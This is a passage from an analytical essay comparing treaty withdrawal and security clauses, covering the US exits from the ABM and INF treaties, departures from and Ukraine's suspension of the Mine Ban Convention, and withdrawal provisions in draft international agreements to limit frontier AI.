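In March 2001 Putin had compared the ABM Treaty to an axle holding together other security agreements, which would fall apart without it. His reaction to the US withdrawal announcement that December was much milder. In a televised address, he called the decision mistaken but accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances. He assured Russians that they were not in danger, because their missiles had long been able to overcome missile defences. He urged the United States to put new cuts in offensive weapons into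 a binding agreement.

Russia's formal response concerned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia's parliament approved the treaty in the spring of 2000 through a ratification law, which is translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*. The law lists six "extraordinary events" that would entitle Russia to use START II's withdrawal clause, including American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

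A trigger like this has advantages over the general language of the 2001 notice. Withdrawal from a treaty is public and dated, so nobody can dispute whether it has happened, and the United States knew more than a year ahead what Russia might do in return. Other items on the Russian list were much vaguer. One covered any country's military decisions that threatened Russia's security, and the law also allowed for "any other extraordinary situation". Russia wrote the list itself rather than agreeing on a definition with the United States. Before Russia could withdraw, its president had to try to remove the threat and consult parliament.

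Russia did not need the trigger to withdraw from START II, because the treaty was not in force. Another article of the law barred Russia from completing ratification until the United States had approved several 1997 agreements, including those on the ABM Treaty, and the United States never approved them. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American exit, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by a signatory's duty not to undermine the treaty before it took effect.

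The threat of losing START II did not deter the United States. Bellona (2002) notes that American officials had repeatedly said they would not regard multiple warheads on Russian missiles as a significant threat. Vladimir Zhirinovsky, a nationalist deputy speaker of the Russian parliament, called the day of the exit a "holiday" because Russia could now do whatever it wanted. Naming a trigger in advance makes a later withdrawal easier to check, but it deters the other side only if that side values what it would lose.

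### What followed

The early results were better than many critics had feared. On 24 May 2002, before the exit took effect, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012, a cut of nearly two thirds. The two countries agreed on even lower limits in 2010. In *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative*, Bush (2002) said the United States would begin fielding defences and described the first of them as "modest".

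Supporters think the system is too small to start an arms race. Secretary of State Colin Powell said in 2001 that the defences were not aimed at Russia or China, and *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming* (Dodge, 2020) confirmed that the homeland system was still not designed to stop either country's missiles. Dodge also wrote that advances in Iran's and North Korea's long-range missiles would soon force a decision about the system's future, which suggests that the 2001 notice was right about the direction of the threat.

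The critics' predictions came to look more accurate over time. Senator Carl Levin had warned of a costly cycle of offensive and defensive weapons, and Senator Joseph Biden had expected China to enlarge its arsenal, followed by India and Pakistan. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear delivery systems and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. China has also greatly expanded its nuclear forces, although much of that growth came nearly two decades after the withdrawal.

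The withdrawal probably contributed to the later build-up without being its main cause, though it is hard to say how much. Russian legislators had resisted START II for years, partly over money and NATO's expansion, so Russia might have kept its multiple-warhead missiles anyway. A leader who wants new weapons also has a reason to blame the United States for them. Still, even though the American system is small, military planners in Moscow and Beijing have to consider what it could become in twenty years, and the treaty had limited that.

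### Why the clause constrained so little

The United States met every requirement of Article XV that an outsider could check, whereas North Korea did not meet the NPT's notice requirement when it tried to leave that treaty with one day's notice in January 2003. But the American administration never had to identify a particular event, show that the danger was urgent or convince anyone else. It decided to escape the treaty's limits before it chose a legal ground for doing so. A condition does little to restrain a government's policy if the government can satisfy it by describing the policy it has already chosen.

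A lawful withdrawal does not by itself prove that a clause places no real limit on leaving. American supreme interests may really have been in jeopardy, in which case Article XV worked as its drafters intended. The United States also stayed in the treaty for 29 years, under presidents who disliked it and even after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the wording of the clause was the same throughout, while by 2001 the likely consequences of leaving had become less serious. Russia wanted good relations with the United States, and many American analysts thought Russia could not afford an arms build-up.

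The notice period gave the two governments time to finish the Moscow Treaty before the ABM Treaty's limits ended. Kirgis worried that if Russia accepted the American reasons for withdrawing, other countries might cite them as a precedent for leaving treaties with similar clauses. In the Moscow Treaty, Bush and Putin dropped the requirement to give reasons, so either country could leave on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events or a threat to its supreme interests. The Bush administration told the Senate that this gave both sides more flexibility.

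## The INF Treaty and the Mine Ban Convention: exits that turned on facts others could check

The American notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty described a general danger and named no particular event. In February 2019 the United States used the same kind of clause to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, this time citing a Russian missile. The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (the Mine Ban Convention) lets a party leave for any reason it is willing to explain, but not while it is fighting a war. Five of Russia's neighbours left while they were at peace, but Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war.

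### The missile behind the INF withdrawal

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987. It banned the possession, production and flight-testing of ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 both countries had destroyed theirs. Its withdrawal clause did not require a breach by the other side, but the United States gave one as its reason for withdrawing.

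The South China Morning Post's *Trump formally suspends US role in missile treaty with Russia* reports that American governments had accused Russia of a violation since at least 2014, under President Obama. The accusation concerned the 9M729, a cruise missile that NATO calls the SSC-8. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had allegedly disguised its development. The treaty allowed a country to test sea- or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. By his account, the tests together gave Russia a mobile missile of the banned range.

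*US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (Chin, 2019) reports that by January 2019 Western officials had counted four battalions with nearly 100 missiles. The United States put the missile's maximum range at 2,500 kilometres. It published these conclusions but not the tracking data behind them.

NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation on 4 December 2018. Their support carries some weight because European governments had good reason to preserve a treaty banning missiles that could reach their cities from Russia. But the allies depended partly on American intelligence, so their finding was not fully independent.

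Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of several of its own. *US to Begin INF Treaty Pullout Next Month* (Borger, 2019) reports that Russia also offered to let American experts inspect the missile, and that the United States refused in mid-January. A week later the Russian defence and foreign ministries displayed parts of the system to journalists and military attachés near Moscow, an event pictured in NTD's *US Formally Withdraws From Missile Treaty With Russia*. Russian officers gave the range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit. Observers could not determine the missile's range by looking at its casing, so the display proved very little. A technical inspection might have shown more, and by refusing one the United States made its case look weaker than it probably was.

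No neutral body could settle the dispute over the missile's range. Neither country accepted the general jurisdiction of the ICJ, and the treaty's commission let the parties discuss complaints but could decide nothing without their agreement. The treaty's inspections, which had mainly covered listed sites, had ended in 2001, as the two governments had planned. After that, each side relied on its own satellites and sensors. The missile's range was a matter of fact, but the only outsiders who could check it were governments with good intelligence services.

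Better evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. A Ukrainian military source said one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not neutral, but if the figure is even roughly right, the American accusation was correct.

### Suspension and notice on the same day

On 4 December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply with the INF Treaty, according to *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement* (2019), published by the Polish institute PISM. When the deadline passed, the United States immediately suspended its obligations, citing Russia's material breach. It also gave six months' notice of withdrawal, stating that Russia's continued noncompliance had jeopardized US supreme interests. Russia then suspended the treaty too.

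The suspension removed most of the notice period's value because, unlike in the ABM case, neither government considered itself bound during the six months. The period served mainly as a last deadline for Russia, which could still have stopped the withdrawal by destroying the missiles. In its statement of 2 August 2019, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), the United States said the withdrawal was taking effect because Russia had not destroyed them. Russia at least knew exactly what the United States wanted, which nobody could have learned from the ABM notice.

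Although the United States cited a Russian breach, it was still suspected of having other motives. President Trump had complained in October 2018 that China, which was outside the treaty, was free to build the same missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) notes that Congress had already ordered the Defense Department to begin developing a new ground-launched cruise missile. The United States tested one 16 days after leaving. In its defense, the White House cited nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings with Russia. The motives matter less here than they did for the ABM Treaty, because a serious Russian breach would have entitled the United States to leave even if it also wanted missiles to use against China. Without such a breach, the official reason was false, however sincerely anyone in Washington worried about China.

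### Article 20 of the Mine Ban Convention

The Mine Ban Convention forbids its parties to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Its withdrawal clause, Article 20, does not mention extraordinary events or supreme interests. A withdrawing state must notify the other parties, the UN secretary-general as depositary and the Security Council, and must give "a full explanation of the reasons". The withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice. If the state is "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

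The wartime bar serves the convention's purpose. Armies lay mines mostly in wars, so a ban that a state could drop once fighting began would apply mainly when states had little reason to break it. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that other treaties on the conduct of war take the same approach. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 are the best-known example.

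The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons combines a bar of this kind with a supreme-interests clause. A party that invokes the clause must give twelve months' notice, and if it is a party to an armed conflict when the notice period ends, the treaty continues to bind it until it no longer is. The state judges its own reasons for leaving, but other governments can see whether it is in an armed conflict. The bar therefore stops a state from leaving during a war, the emergency most likely to jeopardize its supreme interests.

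### Five states leave in time

No party had left the Mine Ban Convention before 2025. Tomiko Ichikawa (2025), the Japanese ambassador who was to preside over the parties' next annual meeting, noted this with "deep regret" in *Statement by the 22MSP President* when the three Baltic states gave notice in June 2025. Finland and Poland followed within two months. The United Nations circulated the five notices to the other parties in *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland*.

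| State | Notice received | Date of effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war is an existential threat, and Estonia needs the widest choice of defences |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Nothing else can replace what mines add to other weapons |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would slow an invasion and help deter one |
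| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Finland must be ready for long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Hostile states could exploit Poland's restraint |

Lithuania gave the most detailed explanation for withdrawing, and even described the psychological pressure that mines put on enemy soldiers. Finland's explanation was three sentences long and did not mention Russia. Article 20 requires a full explanation, but nobody has the power to reject an inadequate one, so the duty to give reasons was little more than a formality.

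Other parties and the UN criticized the decisions, and the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* counts them as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. But the five states' right to leave was not in serious doubt. The legal test was whether each state was at war when its six-month notice period ended, and none was. Nobody had to assess how likely a Russian invasion was or whether mines would help stop one.

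That test is simpler than the ones in the GATT or the NPT, but it can still produce hard cases. In September 2025, three weeks into Poland's notice period, Polish and allied aircraft shot down Russian drones over Poland. If such clashes had continued into February, someone might have argued that Poland was engaged in an armed conflict and had to stay in the convention. Poland left on schedule and has since announced that it may produce mines and lay them along its borders. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Convention President on Potential Production and Deployment of AP Mines in Europe* records the convention president's response. Finland also plans to bring mines back into its defences.

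### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine first tried to withdraw, and its president signed a decree to that effect on 29 June 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) gives the foreign ministry's reasons. Russia, which never joined the convention, had used mines in Ukraine since 2014 and on a mass scale since 2022. The ministry said this gave Russia an advantage that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined, and that it restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself.

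Under Article 20, however, a withdrawal would have taken effect only after the war, when Ukraine would have had much less use for it. In July parliament voted instead to suspend the convention until Russia's aggression ends. Bereziuk, in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*, reports 299 votes in favour. The one-sentence notice to the UN, published as the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), says that Ukraine decided to suspend the convention "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention as of 17 July, the day before it notified the depositary. The notice gives no reasons and does not say which article Ukraine relied on. The Ukrainian law cited Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances.

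The Mine Ban Convention has no provision for suspension. Kolb accepts the argument that a state with the right to withdraw may also take the smaller step of suspending its obligations, but he thinks suspension must then meet the same conditions as withdrawal. Under those conditions, Ukraine's suspension would begin when the war ended, which is when parliament intended it to stop.

Ukraine's remaining option is the general law of treaties. It cannot use Russia's conduct as a ground for suspending the Mine Ban Convention, because Russia is not a party and so cannot breach it. Complying is hard for Ukraine but not impossible. Its only plausible ground is Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on changed circumstances, which Kolb thinks is at least arguable. Ukraine may have joined on the assumption that it would not face an invader free to use mines. It also did nothing to cause the change, unlike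 several governments that have pleaded an emergency. But Kolb notes that no international tribunal has accepted a claim of changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force.

Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) goes further, citing Article 73 of the Vienna Convention to argue that Article 62 does not apply at all in armed conflict. This seems too strong because, under Article 73, the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities between states, which leaves open how a war affects a treaty.

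A better argument against Ukraine is that Article 62 does not cover changes the parties foresaw. The drafters of the Mine Ban Convention foresaw that a party might be at war, since they wrote a rule for it. They may also have considered a situation like Ukraine's. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *ICBL Statement on Universalization* (2025), negotiators in 1997 rejected a proposal to let parties use mines temporarily, on national security grounds, in a conflict with a state outside the convention. The campaign opposes any suspension and is not a neutral source, but if its account is accurate, Ukraine claimed an exception that the negotiators had rejected.

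Ukraine also skipped the three-month wait that the Vienna Convention normally requires. Kolb concludes that, whatever the merits of its claim, Ukraine could not suspend the Mine Ban Convention immediately and unilaterally.

### The other parties' answer

Several governments formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the convention, including Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Switzerland condemned Russia's war and said it understood Ukraine's difficult position, but considered the suspension incompatible with international law (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, 2025). At the time, it was supporting Ukraine with 100 million Swiss francs for mine clearance.

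The parties took up the question of suspension at their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025. Campaigners feared the parties would say only that the convention did "not provide for" suspension, which Ukraine already knew. After difficult negotiations, the parties adopted a clearer sentence: "The Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations." They also called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to keep engaging with the convention. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) does not list Ukraine among the states that took part. The five departing states, still members that week, all took part.

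This took less than five months, whereas the NPT's parties have avoided ruling on North Korea's status for more than twenty years. The mine ban parties had an easier task, partly because they needed to know only whether Ukraine was at war, and Ukraine itself gave the war as its reason for acting. They did not need to judge Ukraine's sincerity or how badly it needed mines.

The ruling does not seem to have changed conduct on the battlefield. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) cited Ukrainian military units' own social media posts among the signs that Ukraine was making and using mines, though on an unclear scale. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor, released in November, also found that Ukraine had used them. The meeting could state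 the law but could not enforce it, and few governments wanted to punish a country for how it resisted an invasion. The ruling did deny Ukraine a legal excuse, and it will be harder for the next government at war to claim one.

### Leaving before the bar applies

A wartime bar on withdrawal gives a government that fears attack a reason to leave early. A state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends must stay in the convention, whether it gave notice before or after the attack. Leaving in 2025 was therefore a kind of insurance for Estonia and Finland, which might have stayed if they could have left quickly once an invasion looked certain. The bar kept Ukraine legally bound, but it may also have led some states at peace to leave.

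Kolb suggests it could also make governments hesitate to ratify treaties that might leave them at a disadvantage against an enemy that hasn't joined them. There is little sign of this so far. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined recently, bringing the number of parties to 162 even after the five exits. The two Pacific states face no threat of invasion, but Lebanon has fought repeated wars with Israel, which is not a party.

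## Exit clauses in draft AI agreements

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed a binding treaty that would limit how powerful frontier AI models (the most capable models of the day) may become. Researchers have written drafts, however, and two of them cover withdrawal in enough detail to compare with the arms control clauses they borrow from.

### What governments have agreed so far

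Governments came closest to proposing a treaty in September 2026, when leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The United States and China did not sign.

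A few days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and usually leaves detailed limits for later, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan did not present a draft text, and he thought it was too late to call for a halt.

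The United States and China have agreed on less. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

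Other commitments that month were also voluntary. Governments and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). A UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). None of these texts needs a withdrawal clause, because a government can drop a pledge without giving a legal justification.

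### The MIRI draft and its council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require advance approval for runs above 10^22. Some existing models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, took more than the ban would allow, in its case about 4 × 10^24 operations. Parties would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

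An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* says it might never have more. Council decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff organisation that would track chips and inspect facilities.

The draft has no security exception. Armies and intelligence agencies may not want inspectors in their data centres, so the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access there, but keeps those centres under the same limits.

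### How a party would leave

Article XV, the withdrawal clause, begins with the standard supreme-interests wording, including the words "if it decides". The departing state alone would judge its grounds for leaving, as North Korea did when it left the NPT and the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty.

Article XV's notice requirements are looser than those of the two treaties it is modelled on. Both treaties make a departing state name the events it relies on, but Article XV does not. It also requires the state to notify only the technical body, not the other parties or the UN Security Council. This may be an oversight. A duty to give reasons did little to restrain North Korea, but it was the only duty the ICJ found France had broken in the Djibouti case.

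After giving notice, the departing state must wait 12 months, compared with three under the NPT and six under the ABM Treaty. During that year it must help the technical body and the council's members certify that, once outside, it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI. It must also hand over its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to a custodian that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they found in earlier withdrawal clauses. Luxembourg's proposal for the NPT would have let a departing state keep its nuclear plants, subject to inspection, whereas a state leaving this agreement would lose the equipment.

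Other articles prepare for an exit. Before a party can buy machinery for making AI chips, the council must weigh the risk that the buyer will later withdraw. The council may also cap annual chip production, so that no party can stockpile enough chips to build superintelligence soon after leaving. The paper treats factories as a greater concern than chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory keeps producing new ones.

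### Protective Actions after exit

A state that has left would still be exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions. Under Article XII, a party may act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the state is building superintelligence or is about to. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization has that aim, so a former member could become a target by training a model smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

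Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council normally come first. If these fail or there is no time for them, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publicly explain its purpose and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action.

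This makes the enforcement clause partly self-judging too. The attacking state itself decides whether the evidence is credible, and the review may come only after the attack. If the attacker is the United States or China, it can also veto any finding against it.

The legal basis is uncertain because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. Members could promise each other not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a state that never joined. A former member is a harder case, because the Vienna Convention lets a treaty specify which duties continue after withdrawal. Even so, most international lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a rule that no treaty can override.

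Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea in Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and they did not include military strikes, so they lend little support to a right for one government to bomb another's data centres.

### Can the council hold its own members to the terms?

If a small country gave notice of withdrawal, the United States and China could jointly supervise the removal of its chips. The United States, however, would stay on the council for 12 months after giving notice itself, and nothing in the draft suspends its vote. It could reject every proposed custodian for its chips, refuse a short-notice inspection and block a finding that it had broken the agreement. China would still have its own intelligence and the right to take Protective Actions, but it could hardly use that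 right against a nuclear power.

An earlier version of the draft avoids some of this. It appears in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to a book by two MIRI researchers, and its Article XV is nearly the same. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides most questions by majority, so the other members could outvote a great power that was withdrawing. It is doubtful that Washington or Beijing would join on those terms. The later draft gives both a veto because no agreement would work without them.

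Scher and colleagues mention three stronger ways to deter withdrawal but leave them out of Article XV:

- Off-switches inside chip clusters would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Hardware locks would make new chips stop working unless several parties kept renewing their licences.
- Parties could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

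Another article of the draft already allows the council to disable chips remotely when nobody can verify what they are doing. But the council needs consensus, so neither superpower could use this article against the other. A mutual off-switch would be a much better guarantee because it would need no consent from the government losing its chips, but it would also be dangerous. Each government could threaten the other's data centres in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, and so could a hacker who found the switch. The switch may not be reliable either, since the paper accepts that current technology probably has flaws that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring.

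### Would the clause help in a real emergency?

If the United States learned that China was secretly training a model far above the limit, that would clearly be an extraordinary event. But if the United States withdrew, it would have to give up its own chips within a year, when it might want them most. It would do better to stay in the agreement, demand an inspection and threaten Protective Actions.

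This result is intentional. The draft is based on the view that superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, so no country could protect its supreme interests by building one. If that view is right, it makes sense to let a state leave only without its chips. But a government that thinks it or a rival could control such a system would consider the right of withdrawal useless in the emergency it fears most.

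The clause may also encourage states to cheat rather than withdraw lawfully. A state that gives notice loses its chips and may still face Protective Actions. If it stays in and conceals a project, it keeps the chips and faces the same penalty only if someone finds out. The draft mainly rewards staying by letting a state continue to run existing AI models on monitored hardware. This is valuable, but a government determined to build something better might not think it enough.

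There is some flexibility short of withdrawal. The head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it for longer. This could help if the limits became too loose, for instance if new methods made small training runs dangerous. It would be less useful to a party that wanted to exceed the limits, since either superpower could veto the change.

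The draft's authors acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the NPT, and that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. *If Anyone Builds It* says that the companion version was written by people "not well-versed in international law" and that most of its numbers are guesses.

### A five-year agreement with four months' notice

A shorter agreement reduces the need for an exit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Finke asks how a cap on training like MIRI's should end. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, that a few weaker AI powers stay out, and that no party can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

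Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions must deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would have to accept the conditions, and if they could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In the meantime, a party could withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

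That figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members want to be free of the limit before the centre is ready, so that the outsider cannot overtake them. The notice period should therefore be no longer than the construction time. The fastest current plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but developers finished one frontier facility in about four months, and Finke uses the shorter time.

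The notice period would be at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. It is a month longer than the NPT's, which Finke's appendix mistakenly gives as six months.

The reasoning is clearer than for most notice periods, but the answer depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that members detect the construction on the first day and give notice immediately, and that the cap is so high that reaching it takes roughly a whole American data centre. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations, a thousand H100 chips running at half their rated speed would reach the limit in a little over three weeks. An outsider could fit them into an existing building, so four months' notice would be far too long.

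The notice periods in the two drafts also protect different parties. MIRI's 12 months give the remaining parties time to remove the departing party's chips, while the other draft's four months let a party leave before an outsider catches up. Finke estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If the United States left the four-month agreement in order to race, China would get four months' warning, and the United States would keep all its hardware.

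### Low marks for "extraordinary events"

Finke also grades seven ways of deciding when to relax or end the limits. The criteria include accuracy, or how well a condition tracks whether the risks from AI have fallen, and verifiability, or how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Extraordinary events score low on both. They score medium on precedent and high only on preserving sovereignty, because the state keeps control of the decision. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness scores high on accuracy, but no earlier treaty has relied on anything like it.

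The low mark for accuracy is slightly unfair, because a withdrawal clause is meant for emergencies, not for showing that AI has become safe. The low mark for verifiability is a more serious problem, as the ABM withdrawal showed. The scenario on which the four months are based would be fairly easy to check, because a large data centre under construction is visible by satellite. But the proposal uses the arms control formula instead of making that event the trigger for withdrawal.

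A party could also end the agreement without claiming an emergency, by refusing to accept any conditions or extension and letting it expire after five years. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of parties approve the next phase, which would remove this veto. The paper also warns that companies expecting the limits to expire could spend the last years preparing for a burst of development.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI. The paper cites the controversial uses of the NPT and ABM withdrawal clauses and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But the Washington treaty also had an exit. Any party could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

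An emergency could come from a cheating member as well as from an outsider. Without a withdrawal clause, a state would have to rely on the general law of treaties. It could invoke a material breach if a member cheated. If a new competitor emerged outside the treaty, it would have to plead a fundamental change of circumstances, which Finke thinks might apply. But that ground excludes foreseen changes, and the treaty's negotiators will surely have discussed the possibility of a new competitor before anyone signs.

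### The Council of Europe's carve-out

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty produced by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable a model may be.

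Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

A state that invokes the GATT's security exception departs from a rule that applies to it, whereas the AI convention's rules don't apply to national security activities at all. An intelligence agency can therefore use an AI system for decades in peacetime without claiming unusual circumstances. The government doesn't have to notify anyone or give reasons, and the exemption has no end date.

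The carve-out omits the words "it considers", so a court following the ICJ's reasoning in the Nicaragua case could decide for itself whether an activity was related to national security. But the convention does not refer disputes to a court. Parties are to settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the conference of the parties.

A party may also leave at any time and for any reason. Its denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. Few governments would need to leave for security reasons, since their most sensitive activities are already exempt.

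A broad carve-out weakens a human rights treaty relatively little, because most uses of AI remain covered. It would defeat the purpose of a treaty limiting frontier AI, because a government could move its largest training runs to a military data centre without breaching the treaty.

### The five questions applied to the AI texts

| Question | MIRI draft | Five-year proposal | Council of Europe convention |
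|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened? | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | Extraordinary events, not defined | Nothing; the activity need only relate to national security |
| Who decides? | The departing state | Apparently the departing state | Each party in practice |
| What notice and reasons? | 12 months; no reasons | Four months; reasons not specified | None for the carve-out; about three months to leave, without reasons |
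| Who may review? | Nobody for the decision to leave; the council oversees the removal of chips | Not specified | No court; the parties may discuss disputes |
| What duties survive? | No new duties, but continued exposure to Protective Actions | Not specified | Other international law continues to apply |

Neither of the researchers' drafts explains what would count as an extraordinary event in AI. A rival's secret training run presumably would. It is much less clear whether a recession blamed on the limits or new evidence that superintelligence was safe would count. Under the MIRI draft, a state would not have to identify the event when it withdrew.

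The other large gap is the review of withdrawals. Finke expressly leaves aside what should happen if other parties consider a withdrawal illegitimate, although the paper cites North Korea as an example of that problem. Neither draft settles whether a state may leave while it is in breach, or whether it may suspend its withdrawal notice and revive it years later.

The MIRI draft also has no rule for what happens to its council if one of the two superpowers completes its withdrawal. Unless the council had added members by then, the remaining government would form a consensus by itself. It could rewrite the agreement, set the limits for every other party and review its own Protective Actions.

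## What the cases share, where they differ, and what using a clause costs

The table below compares the legal cases on the five questions about any escape clause. A state that withdraws from a treaty always remains responsible for its earlier breaches under the law of treaties, so for withdrawals the column on surviving duties lists only what else survives.

| Case | What must have happened? | Who decides? | What notice and reasons? | Who may review? | What duties survive? | What followed |
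|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France refuses Djibouti's request, 2005 | Likely harm to essential interests | France, in good faith | Reasons | ICJ, because France agreed | The rest of the convention | The refusal stood, but France had broken its duty to give reasons |
| Russia's transit bans, 2014–16 | War or other emergency | A panel on the emergency, Russia on necessity | None in the clause | WTO panel | The rest of the GATT | Russia won in 2019 |
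| Saudi and American trade measures, 2017–20 | The same | The same | None in the clause | WTO panels, until an appeal nobody could hear | The rest of the trade agreements | Saudi Arabia lost in part and later settled; the US lost and kept its measures |
| Argentina's Emergency Law, 2002 | A threat to public order or essential security | The tribunal | None in the clause | Investment tribunals | The rest of the treaty, and full duties once the crisis ends | Five conflicting rulings, two of them annulled |
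| Colombia's taking of land | A security need | Colombia, in good faith | None in the clause | Investment tribunal | The rest of the agreement | The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 |
| North Korea leaves the NPT, 1993 and 2003 | Extraordinary events jeopardizing supreme interests | North Korea | Three months, with reasons | Nobody on the grounds | No inspections | A nuclear test in 2006; its status is still unsettled |
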